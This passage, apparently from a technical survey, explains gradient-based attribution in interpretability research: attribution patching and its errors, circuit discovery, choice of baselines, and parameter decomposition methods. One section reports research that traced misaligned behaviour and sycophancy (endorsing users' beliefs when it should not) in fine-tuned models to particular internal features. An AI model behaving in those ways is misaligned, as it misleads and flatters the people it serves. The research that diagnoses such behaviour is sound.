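Checking the top candidates catches components that attribution patching overestimates, but it misses important components whose estimates are near zero. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) looked for such components in *AtP*, using open models from the Pythia family with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They found two common causes of these misses and proposed a fix for each.

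One cause is the saturated attention described earlier. Suppose one of two tokens scores 10 points higher than the other, and the reference query makes the scores equal. The first token's weight falls from 0.99995 to 0.5, but the gradient predicts a fall of only about 0.0005, a thousand times too small. The repair recomputes the attention weights exactly, using the reference query or key, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network:

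estimate = (new weights − old weights) · ∇M(old weights).

Doing this for all queries and keys costs less than two extra forward passes.

Gradient-based estimates can also miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component in a 12-layer model raises the metric by 1 directly but lowers it by 0.9 through one later layer, for a true effect of 0.1. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −0.99, an error of only 10%, the estimated total is 0.01. GradDrop addresses this by running the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time. It adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by 11 instead of 12, because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero. Here, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives 1, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01, so the result is (1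 + 10 × 0.01) / 11 = 0.1. The exact match with the true effect is a coincidence, but the larger estimate makes the component less likely to be missed.

Kramár and colleagues compared methods by how many forward passes they needed to find and verify the most important components. Attribution patching needed fewer than all the alternatives, including patching components in groups, and the repairs reduced the number further. On a prompt pair about cities and countries in the largest model, many of the components that attribution patching missed were queries and keys, and the attention repair recovered most of them. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation depends on the prompt. They recommend both repairs for a single prompt pair, but for many prompts they recommend only the attention repair for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

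The ranking may still miss some important components. A further check patches random groups of the low-ranked components and uses the results to calculate an upper bound on the effect of any one of them.

### How large are the errors?

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the errors of attribution patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects.

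Most of this error comes from curvature. If M(a) = a² and patching moves a from 1 to 3, M rises by 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, so the linear estimate of the rise is 2 × 2 = 4. The second-order term of the Taylor expansion, half the second derivative times the squared change, is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which accounts for the rest. In a language model, the curvature comes mainly from the layers after the patched component. When Zhang and Wang corrected only for the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, the error exceeded 750%.

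Adding the second-order term for the whole network usually helped:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | With second-order term | Same correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, completing a span of years | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction did little for factual recall, and on Pythia-410M a single step made the estimates worse. But it can recover important components. In GPT-2, a head that detects repeated names has the seventh-largest true effect. Attribution patching ranks it 27th, and the correction moves it up to 12th.

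The correction is hard to justify because, by Zhang and Wang's own count, it takes one forward and two backward passes per component, while patching that component exactly takes one forward pass. They also propose a score for identifying unreliable estimates, but computing it requires the same second-order term. IG has a similar problem when applied to one component at a time. By completeness, it gives the full effect of patching that component, which a single run would give exactly. IG saves computation only when many components can share the same gradients.

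A few exact measurements can also improve the estimates for other components, because the errors for many components on a single prompt have the same sign. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patch a small, representative sample of neurons and add the median error to every unmeasured estimate. They use their remaining measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, they made 256 measurements per layer. The average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same amount of time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates. Both approaches found nearly all of the top ten neurons, so the benefit is mainly more accurate effect sizes.

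Errors can also recur across prompts. For factual recall, corrections that Zhang and colleagues learned on earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79%, but for one model on IOI, the same approach increased the error by 52%.

Attribution patching may be accurate in one model but not in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested two models that control robots using images and written instructions. Attribution patching correlated at 0.946 with activation patching in GR00T N1.7 but at only 0.089 in π0.5. For one kind of input change in π0.5, it predicted a large positive effect, but activation patching found a negative one. Checking a sample of components with activation patching is therefore worthwhile before trusting the estimates for a new model.

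### From components to connections

Attributions for individual heads don't show how the heads work together. Since every component adds its output to the residual stream, the input to a later component is a sum with one term for each earlier component. Each term is a connection, or edge, from a sender to a receiver. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores an edge by

(sender's reference output − sender's actual output) · gradient of M at the receiver's input.

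In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) use edge attribution patching (EAP) to score all the edges with two forward passes and one backward pass, then keep the edges with the largest absolute scores. They compare EAP with ACDC, an algorithm that patches edges one at a time and removes those with little effect. On two of three tasks, the circuits EAP found were closer to the ones researchers had worked out by hand.

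It did so even though the scores were inaccurate. In a small model that completes descriptions of Python functions, EAP scores explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects and were about twice as large as those effects. Rough scores can evidently separate important edges from unimportant ones. EAP fails completely if the metric is the KL divergence from the model's original output, because this divergence is at its minimum of zero before any patching, so every gradient is zero.

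A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that one common version does this incorrectly. It moves the model's input in equal steps, averages the component's gradient over those steps, and multiplies the average by the component's total change. Suppose the input x goes from 0 to 1, the component is y = x² and the output is y². The component's attribution should be 1, but its gradient, 2y = 2x², averages 2/3 over equal steps in x, so this version gives 2/3. Weighting each gradient by how much y changes in that step gives 1, as does moving y itself in equal steps.

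These methods are now in general use. For example, *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) applies attribution-based circuit search to anchoring, in which an initial value shifts a later judgement towards it. The paper first checks that its output metric tracks anchoring.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created a benchmark for comparing methods that find circuits. They keep a circuit, replace everything outside it with activations from a matched prompt, and measure what share of the model's original logit difference remains. One of their scores is the average distance of this share from 1 over many circuit sizes, so 0 is best. Arora and colleagues added results for RelP, the method described earlier that uses the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation. The scores for Llama 3.1 include:

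| Method | Reference | IOI | Multiple choice | Hard science questions | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching on components | matched prompt | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| EAP | mean | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| EAP | matched prompt | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, moving the input | matched prompt | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
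| EAP-IG, moving the activations | matched prompt | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| RelP | matched prompt | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Scoring edges worked much better than scoring whole components. Integrated gradients did no better on average than a single gradient, although it takes several backward passes. The benchmark tests whole circuits, so a method can score well without estimating each patching effect accurately.

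### Which value should replace the activation?

Besides the zero, mean and resampled values described earlier, researchers use noise and matched prompts. Each has a drawback:

| Reference | Where the value comes from | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | a fixed value | the component may never output zero |
| Mean | the average over a dataset | the average may match no real activation |
| Resampled | a randomly chosen prompt | many things change at once |
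| Noised | the same prompt with random noise added to its word vectors | the model never sees such inputs in normal use |
| Matched prompt | a prompt that differs in one respect | anything the prompts share gets no credit |

Early studies of how models recall facts often added noise to the input. Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda compared this with replacing a key word with a similar one and found that the two methods could identify different components. They recommended replacement because noise can push the model into states it does not normally reach. Later work has largely followed this advice, and Mueller and colleagues supply a fixed set of matched prompts with their benchmark so that everyone makes the same comparison.

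In the benchmark, EAP averages 0.08 with matched prompts as the baseline and 0.15 with the mean. However, the benchmark also uses matched prompts to replace everything outside the circuit, which favours methods that use the same baseline. On the hard science questions, the two scores differ by only 0.02.

Even when two prompts are matched, the components we find depend on how the prompts differ. In the IOI example, swapping the two names reveals the components that determine which name is repeated. If we instead replace a name with a random third one, the model has to prefer the right name to an unrelated one, which Mueller and colleagues regard as a different task. Similarly, comparing a prompt about the Eiffel Tower with one about the Colosseum could show how the model recalls where the tower is, but comparing it with its French translation would reveal the components that track the language.

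Carefully matching the two texts matters less for the accuracy of the approximation. Kramár and colleagues also tried attribution patching with two unrelated snippets of text and found it only somewhat less effective.

### Why the direction of patching matters

Noising replaces a component's activation in the run on the actual prompt with a reference activation, which tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts the component's actual activation into the run on the reference prompt, which tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

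Suppose two components, A and B, are both 1 on the actual prompt and 0 on the reference prompt. An AND circuit outputs AB, which is 1 only if both are 1. An OR circuit outputs A + B − AB, which is 1 if at least one is 1. Both circuits output 0 on the reference prompt and 1 on the actual prompt.

| Circuit | Noising A or B alone | Denoising A or B alone | Integrated gradients for each |
|---|---|---|---|
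| AND | output falls from 1 to 0 | output stays at 0 | ½ |
| OR | output stays at 1 | output rises from 0 to 1 | ½ |

The noising results match those of the earlier removal example with x₁x₂ and max(x₁, x₂), and denoising reverses them. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss every component of a circuit.

Attribution patching gives exactly the same results here, so the linear approximation is not causing the problem. In the OR circuit, the gradient for A is 1 − B. This is 0 on the actual prompt, where B is 1, and 1 on the reference prompt, where B is 0. Integrated gradients gives each component ½ in both circuits, so its scores identify all the components but do not distinguish AND from OR.

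Self-repair, described earlier, makes real models behave partly like OR circuits. In GPT-2 Small, for example, backup heads take over when a head that copies the right name stops working. Nanda points out that gradients can reveal these backup heads, because a small change often has a measurable effect even when the effects of a full replacement cancel out.

### Why attributions may not add up across layers

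A mean baseline creates another problem when researchers compare layers, because passing one layer's mean activation through the network generally does not produce the next layer's mean activation.

Suppose a neuron's input h is −1 on half of all prompts and 1 on the other half, and the neuron outputs g = ReLU(h). The mean of h is 0, and ReLU(0) = 0, but the mean of g is ½ because g is 0 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half. If g is the output to explain on a prompt with h = 1, then h contributes 1 − 0 = 1 with the mean of h as the baseline, while g contributes 1 − ½ = ½ with the mean of g as the baseline. Both attributions are complete, but they account for different amounts of the same output because their baselines differ.

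Zero causes the same problem whenever a layer turns zeros into something else, for example by adding biases or applying a sigmoid. We could run the network forward from the mean of an early layer and use the results as baselines for later layers, but those baselines would no longer be the later layers' means.

A reference prompt avoids the problem because a single run on it produces the baselines for every layer. If h is −1 on the reference prompt, g is 0 there, and both h and g contribute 1. With a complete method, the attributions for all the activations at any layer sum to M on the actual prompt minus M on the reference prompt. Attribution patching isn't complete, so approximation errors can still make its totals differ between layers.

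The mismatch matters when researchers follow contributions through several layers or add them up, but it does little harm when they only rank components within one layer.

### Circuits made of neurons

Many researchers believe that single neurons are a poor unit for explaining language models because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Instead, they often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Arora and colleagues tested whether circuits built from neurons need more units than circuits built from SAE features.

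They used Llama 3.1 8B, a model with more than 450,000 neurons, and a standard test of subject-verb agreement. For instance, the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and the matched prompt is "The parent". For each of four sentence types, they computed attributions on 300 prompt pairs and kept the components with the highest scores as the circuit. They then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs by setting every component outside it to its mean. They also set the components inside the circuit to their means and left the rest alone, since removing a good circuit should destroy the model's preference for the right verb.

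Earlier comparisons usually treated the numbers in an MLP's output vector as its neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the MLP, before it combines them into that vector, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Circuits of SAE features were still slightly smaller when the attributions came from integrated gradients, but using RelP eliminated this difference. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. RelP also needed only one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients. The advantage of using activations inside the MLP also held in two Gemma-2 models, where the neurons remained competitive with SAE features.

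Everyday text rarely comes in matched pairs, so the team repeated the test with a zero baseline and again found small circuits. RelP holds the multipliers constant and Llama has no biases, so zeros in one layer give zeros in the next. This makes a zero baseline consistent across layers. Where Llama's MLPs multiply two functions of the same input, RelP halves the gradient to restore completeness.

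The team then traced how a chat-trained version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, 257 neurons passed the attribution threshold. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing "Texas" made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

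These interventions are good evidence that the selected neurons affect the answer. They provide less evidence about the 234 neurons left out of the groups. The researchers had also excluded 12 neurons from all the circuits by hand. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Finding features behind unwanted behaviour

At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing used attribution to search about two million SAE features for causes of bad behaviour. They studied prompts to which the same model sometimes gave an acceptable answer and sometimes a bad one.

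Each feature corresponds to a direction d in the activation space of a middle layer. Let a be the activation at a token of the prompt, ā the average activation over many prompts, and g the gradient of the loss, which is lower when the model finds an answer more likely. Returning the feature to its average would raise the loss by about

−(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d).

A feature scores highly if it is more active than usual and makes the answer more likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged this score over the tokens of the prompt and subtracted the score for the good answer from the score for the bad one. Both answers follow the same prompt, so a and ā are the same for both and only the gradient differs. The difference in scores therefore attributes the model's preference for the bad answer over the good one to the features. The baseline still matters, because a feature at its average level scores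 zero even if the model's choice is very sensitive to it.

One experiment used a model that had been trained to give false health information and had become more broadly misaligned. The researchers compared 35 pairs of answers and selected the 100 features with the largest differences in attribution. Another experiment used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. In both experiments, the researchers then strengthened or weakened each feature while the model wrote new answers, which GPT-5 graded.

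The comparison set was 100 features chosen by how much their activations differed between the misaligned model and a separate, well-behaved one. The features chosen by attribution included more that could change the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. Selecting features by attribution also required only one model.

The same feature, associated with outrage and extreme language, ranked first in both experiments. Strengthening it increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%, which confirms that it can cause both behaviours. The experiments do not test how accurate the attributions were, because the attributions estimate the effect of returning a feature to its average, whereas the researchers strengthened or weakened features.

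## How has attribution been used to break small networks into mechanisms?

Describing a network as a circuit of neurons or attention heads assumes that these are the right units. Researchers at Apollo Research, and later at the interpretability company Goodfire, have tried to derive the units from what the network computes. They began in 2024 with directions in activation space and moved to the weights in 2025. Their first methods relied on gradient attribution, but by June 2025 they had replaced it with directly testing what happens when parts of the weights are removed.

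### Directions in activation space

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method (LIB) that describes each layer's activations with a new set of axes. Ideally, each axis matters to the next layer and affects only a few of that layer's axes.

The local interaction basis (LIB) method works backwards from the last layer. In each layer it applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. It drops directions with almost no variation and rescales the rest to vary equally. It then computes the gradients of the next layer's features on many inputs, picks new axes in order of their effect on that layer, and drops any that have no effect.

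Suppose two activations a₁ and a₂ vary independently and by the same amount, and the next layer computes only ReLU(a₁ + a₂). PCA ranks all directions equally. The gradient is (1, 1) when the ReLU is on and (0, 0) when it is off, so LIB keeps the direction (1, 1) and drops (1, −1).

To measure how strongly two features interact, Bushnaq and colleagues used integrated gradients (IG) with a zero baseline, partly because of Apollo's argument for the straight path. They also treated each bias as a weight on an extra activation that always equals 1, and the baseline sets this activation to zero too. For the earlier example 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (2, 1), IG gave 8.67 and −1.67. If the bias's constant input also starts at zero, each ReLU's input grows in proportion to the distance along the path, so no ReLU switches on partway. IG then gives 10 and −1, with −2 for the constant,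 the same as gradient × input. They could therefore use a single gradient instead of an integral for ReLU layers.

They first tested LIB on one-layer transformers that add two numbers modulo 113. Such networks usually represent the numbers as waves of several frequencies, so a good feature should track a single frequency. Across five networks, about 14 PCA features in the middle layer seemed irrelevant to the output, compared with only 3 LIB features. But LIB features were not reliably better at isolating one frequency. They interacted more sparsely than PCA features across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the MLP in only three.

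LIB did better on small image classifiers with two hidden layers of 60 neurons and about 47% accuracy on ten classes. Keeping 25 connections between each pair of layers was enough to stay within 0.1 percentage points of that accuracy. In each layer, LIB also found a single direction that separated animals from vehicles, while PCA spread this distinction over several directions. Setting LIB's direction to its average value for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. The gain comes from supplying part of the answer, but it confirms that the network uses this direction to distinguish the two categories.

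The method failed on GPT-2 Small. The first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but most of the others had no clear meaning, and PCA features were about as easy to interpret. With either method, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the connections before the model's loss rose by 0.1, which they considered a relatively large increase. They suspected their starting assumption was wrong for language models, because a set of axes can't contain more features than the layer has dimensions.

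### Superposition

A network can store more features than it has dimensions if few of them are active at once, an arrangement called superposition. The standard toy model has five inputs, squeezes them into two dimensions and tries to reconstruct them:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each column of W is the direction that represents one input. After training, the five directions can spread evenly around a circle, 72° apart.

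Suppose the directions have length 1 and only the first input is on, with a value of 1. Before the bias is added, the five outputs are the cosines of the angles between the first direction and each of the five directions: 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A bias of −0.31 and the ReLU then reduce the first output to 0.69 and the others to 0. Slightly longer directions would bring the first output back to 1. But if the first and third inputs are both on, their directions add up to a vector that points along the second. The network then outputs 0.31 for the second input, which is off, and 0 for the two that are on. Superposition therefore works only if such combinations are rare.

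Two axes cannot separate these five features, however we rotate the axes. We can instead split the weight matrix W into a sum of five matrices, each containing one column of W and zeros elsewhere. When an input has only one feature on, the other four matrices make almost no difference.

### Splitting the weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) to find such pieces automatically. They treat all the weights of a network as one long vector θ and look for parameter components that add up to it:

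θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

Each component has an entry for every weight, so it can involve many neurons in several layers. The biases are not decomposed and are always active.

For a given input x, APD estimates the effect of removing component P꜀ from the gradient with respect to the weights. It multiplies each weight's gradient by that weight's entry in P꜀ and adds up the products. If there are d outputs f₁, …, f_d, it combines them with a root mean square:

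A꜀(x) = √( (1/d) Σₒ ( Σᵢ ∂fₒ/∂θᵢ · P꜀,ᵢ )² ).

APD's attribution is gradient × input with weights in place of inputs, and the baseline is a network without the component. For example, the network f = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x) with x = 1 and weights (w₁, w₂) = (2, 3) has output 6 and gradient (3, 2) with respect to the weights. If the components are (2, 0) and (0, 3), each gets an attribution of 6, which is correct because removing either brings the output to 0. If the components are two identical halves, (1, 1.5), each again gets 6, but removing one lowers the output by only 4.5, to 1.5. In both cases the attributions sum to 12, twice the output, because doubling both weights quadruples the output. The attributions are therefore not complete, but APD uses them only to rank the components.

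APD starts from random components and trains them with three terms:

- *Faithfulness*: the components must sum to the original weights. This is narrower than the usual meaning of the word, which concerns how well an explanation matches what a network computes.
- *Minimality*: for each batch of inputs, APD keeps only the components with the highest attributions, runs the network with those alone, and penalises any difference from the original output.
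- *Simplicity*: the components in use should have low rank. A rank-one matrix reads a single direction from its input and writes a single direction to its output, and a matrix of higher rank is a sum of several of these.

Each term rules out a trivial answer that the other two would allow. A single component containing the whole network is faithful and minimal but not simple. Making every weight its own component is faithful and simple but not minimal, because most inputs would need a great many components. Without the faithfulness term, the components could reproduce the outputs by a different method from the one the network uses.

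### What APD recovered

On the toy model with five features in two dimensions, APD found one component for each feature. The components pointed in almost the same directions as the true columns of W, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were only 89% as long. With 40 features in ten dimensions, the similarity was 0.996 and the components were 93.5% as long as the true columns. Braun and colleagues blame the shrinkage on a conflict between the minimality and simplicity terms. The smaller model was also so hard to decompose that they had to compute the attributions from the components rather than from the original network, which did not help elsewhere.

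Their second test, of computation rather than storage, used a network with 50 neurons that learned to approximate 100 functions, yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ), one for each input. With more functions than neurons, the network spread each function over several neurons and used the same neurons for several functions. The researchers called this compressed computation rather than superposition because superposition relies on inputs being rarely active, and they were unsure whether this network did too.

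APD started with 130 components, since some always fell out of use during training, and found one for each of the 100 functions. As a check, the team repeatedly removed half of the components. The output barely changed if the components for the active inputs were kept, but the error rose sharply if they were removed. Some components also helped compute a second function, so the separation wasn't perfect.

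The third network split the 50 neurons between two layers of 25. APD again found components that matched single functions and had weights in both layers, which methods restricted to one layer cannot do. However, more of the components now handled two functions. The researchers also tested APD on a network they had written by hand to compute four wave-like functions. Even in the best run they chose to show, APD assigned some weights to the wrong function.

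### Gradients towards another output

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) still used gradients in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, but no longer required the pieces to sum to the weights. Their method (L3D) measures how far the network's output on an input is from a reference output and computes the gradient of that distance with respect to the weights. It then looks for a set of directions in weight space, only a few of which are needed to reconstruct the gradient for any one input.

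Here the reference is an output rather than the value of a component. The researchers considered a uniform output, the average output and the output for another randomly chosen input. They chose the last because a uniform output does not depend on the data and an average may not resemble any real output. All three seemed to work in early trials, which were not rigorous.

The gradient used for attribution depends on the reference. Suppose a network has outputs w₁x₁ and w₂x₂, with weights (2, 3), so the input (1, 0) gives the output (2, 0). If the reference is the output for the input (0, 1), which is (0, 3), and the distance between outputs is the squared error, then the gradient of that distance with respect to the weights is (4, 0). The second weight's gradient is zero because x₂ is zero, even though the second outputs differ. If the reference is instead the output for (1, 1), which is (2,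 3), the gradient is (0, 0), even though the network used the first weight. A component that produces the same output for both inputs gets no attribution from comparing them. L3D therefore has to average over many references when it measures how much a direction matters for an input.

L3D recovered the expected structure in four kinds of toy network, though its reconstructions of the gradients were rough:

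| Network | What L3D found | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Five features in two dimensions | one direction per feature | 19% |
| Ten inputs mixed into ten outputs through five hidden neurons | one direction per input | 6.4% |
| Five squares xᵢ² computed in four hidden layers | one direction per square | 32% |
| One attention block of a small story-writing model | 100 directions, many of them interpretable | 40% |

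The fourth toy network, which is not in the table, had 30 inputs that switched on and off in groups of five. L3D found one direction for each of the six groups. Some of the error came from settings that the team kept the same throughout, which for the squares allowed less than one direction per input on average.

Chrisman and colleagues also moved the weights along a single direction, which mostly changed the outputs for the relevant inputs. In the superposition model, they could switch off a feature completely. They called it somewhat surprising that gradients at one point worked so well, and suspected that this depends on large networks having more parameters than they need.

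### Why did the researchers drop gradient attribution?

The saturated softmax described earlier was the clearest theoretical objection to APD's use of gradient attributions. If a parameter component gives one token a large lead over the others in an attention head, the gradient hardly reflects the effect of removing that component. APD will therefore rank it far too low and may leave it out of the minimality run. APD then trains the selected components to make up for the missing one, so the attribution error becomes an error in the decomposition. Attribution patching can make the same attribution error, but a researcher can check its result by patching, and the network being explained does not change.

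The APD paper had already raised this problem and suggested IG or learned masks as possible solutions. None of APD's test networks contained a softmax, so the problem doesn't explain APD's errors on them. The paper was predicting that it would arise in transformers.

APD's most obvious practical weakness was that it required choosing how many components to keep, and nobody knows the right number in advance for a real language model. In the network with 100 functions, each input was on 1% of the time, so keeping an average of one component per example seemed natural. Some batches then had more active inputs than APD could select components for, so more components took on two complete functions. Allowing an average of 1.28 components reduced this, but APD then spread some functions over several components.

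The method was also computationally demanding. Each component is as large as the set of weights it helps to explain, so 130 components for the toy network's 100,000 MLP weights require at least 13 million numbers. If the number of components grew in proportion to the number of weights, the total count would grow with the square of the network's size.

### Random partial removal

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed all three problems with a new method, SPD, which splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. In the toy network, a subcomponent of the 50 × 1,000 input matrix needs 1,050 numbers instead of 50,000. However, each subcomponent belongs to a single layer, so researchers must afterwards group the ones that work together.

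SPD also replaces the attribution formula with a prediction. For each subcomponent, a very small neural network looks at how strongly the current activations match the direction that the subcomponent reads. It outputs a causal importance g between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number

m = g + (1 − g)r, with r drawn evenly from 0 to 1.

SPD always keeps a subcomponent with importance g = 1 in full. With g = 0.2, it keeps a random share between 20% and 100%, and with g = 0, a random share between 0% and 100%. Training penalises changes in the network's output, which raises the importance of subcomponents that the output depends on. A second penalty pushes all importances down. Together, the two penalties should produce the lowest importances that still leave the output intact, without anyone setting the number of active subcomponents.

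The random amounts are essential because components could pass APD's tests without revealing anything about how the original network works. Suppose we train a separate expert network for each of many tasks and use these experts as the components. Their sum will not match the original weights, but we can divide the difference equally among them, which barely changes any single expert if there are enough of them. The components then sum to the original weights, and each does its own task alone. The APD paper describes this counterexample and proposes to exclude it by requiring that the unused components can be removed partially and in any combination. SPD, unlike APD, trains for this condition. The experts fail it because leaving several of them partly in place disrupts the one that is needed.

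Random removal also detects backups that a gradient misses. In the OR circuit from the previous section, the output is A + B − AB, and both gradients are zero when A and B are both 1. If SPD gave both an importance of zero, it would sometimes weaken both at once and the output would fall. It can avoid this by giving A an importance of 1 and B an importance of 0, since the output then stays at 1 however much B is weakened. The opposite assignment works equally well. A subcomponent can therefore have an importance of 1 even if removing it alone wouldn't change the output, and importances are not shares of the output.

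SPD did better than APD on nearly every toy network:

| Network | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| Five features in two dimensions | right directions, 89% of true length | right directions, 99% of true length |
| 40 features in ten dimensions | right directions, 93.5% of true length | right directions, 101% of true length |
| The same two networks with an extra layer that copies its input | failed | recovered |
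| 100 functions, one layer of 50 neurons | 100 components, some partly covering a second function | 100 subcomponents in the input matrix, one joint mechanism in the output matrix |
| 100 functions, two layers of 25 neurons | recovered with more errors | recovered, but sensitive to the random starting point |
| 102 functions, three layers of 17 neurons | struggled beyond two layers | recovered, but sensitive to the random starting point |

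The two methods give different results for the network with 100 functions. APD split the matrix that carries the neurons' outputs forward into about 100 parts, one per function. SPD split it into 50 subcomponents that are active together on every input, which suggests a single mechanism that passes on everything the neurons produce. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that APD was wrong because of the number of components it was set to keep, but they say they were originally unsure which result was correct. Although a toy model's mechanisms are supposed to be known in advance, identifying them in this matrix was partly a matter of judgement.

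The comparison does not show how much the gradient-based attributions hurt APD, because SPD changed the attribution method, the shape of the components and the rule for selecting them all at once. SPD also no longer needed the simplicity term that had caused shrinkage. The researchers think all of these changes probably contributed to the improvement. Testing an APD variant with exact removal effects, or an SPD variant with gradient-based importances, would have isolated the effect of the attribution method.

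SPD's results also depend on how strongly it penalizes importance. If the penalty is too weak, many subcomponents are active for one function, while too strong a penalty pushes the importances well below 1 and makes the output worse. The team found the penalty strength easier to adjust than APD's fixed number of components.

### The most damaging removals

Random removals can miss a rare but harmful combination, especially with thousands of subcomponents. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore keep the random removals but also search for the most damaging ones. Their method, adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), uses gradients to adjust how much of each subcomponent to remove, within the range its importance allows, so that the output changes as much as possible. It then trains the subcomponents and importances to withstand these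 removals. VPD also adds a term that discourages subcomponents from being active on many inputs, since two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes fit into one rank-one matrix.

VPD divided 24 weight matrices in a four-layer language model into 38,912 subcomponents. The model has 67 million parameters, about 28 million of which are outside the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. Only 9,972 subcomponents remained in use after training, and an average of 205 were active at each token.

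The number of subcomponents in use did not increase in runs that made up to four times as many available. The requirement to survive partial removal helps explain this. Suppose the method split one mechanism into many near-copies, each tailored to a few inputs, and marked only one as important at a time. The tests would leave some of the other copies switched on, and the combined output would be too large.

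Some subcomponents had roles that spanned the usual architectural units, such as attention heads. For example, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both active on over 96% of tokens, together made several attention heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced that attention. In another case, where the text required a closing angle bracket, the model gave it a probability of 0.547. Removing one of two MLP subcomponents lowered this to 0.158 or 0.243, depending on which was removed, and removing both lowered it to 0.046.

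How well the decomposition reproduces the model depends on what happens to the subcomponents it marks as unimportant. The table gives the model's loss in predicting text (lower is better) and the share of the original training compute at which the model had reached the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents in place | 2.72 | 82.4% |
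| Random partial removal | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Removing the subcomponents assigned zero importance raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94, so together they still contribute something. This small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in training compute, because the last part of a language model's improvement takes most of the compute.

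The gaps were larger when the adversary searched for harmful removals. After 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, and the model still produced text that was not entirely nonsensical. The divergence rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 25.3 after 160. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition is not at all robust to a search that long, but argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

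### Six subcomponents or 150?

After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. The VPD team looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that keeps this prediction likely. Six were enough when the team tested only complete removal of all the others. Four of the six carry information from "princess" to the next position through attention, and two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. When the team also required the prediction to survive random and adversarial removals, it needed 150 subcomponents.

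| What happens to the other subcomponents | Probability of "her" with the six | Probability of "her" with the 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed in proportion to their unimportance | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Removed by random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Removed in the most damaging way | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The last row shows that the set of six is not a complete explanation. It can produce the right word, and does so for "The lady lost" too, but it doesn't suppress the parts of the model that would predict other words. In the first two tests, both sets make "her" more likely than the original model does, which suggests that they lack something that normally competes with it. The set of 150 is a more complete explanation, but it is very hard for a person to understand, and the researchers did not try to interpret all of it.

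At this stage, the team uses gradient attribution again to connect the subcomponents. They score each link by multiplying three numbers: the gradient of the later subcomponent's activation with respect to the earlier one's, the earlier one's activation, and its importance. They block the gradient through all other subcomponents, so the score measures only the direct effect. As in gradient × input, the implicit baseline is an activation of zero. The team notes that the saturated softmax can distort these scores too, but they now use the scores only to describe how the subcomponents interact and no longer to determine what the subcomponents are.

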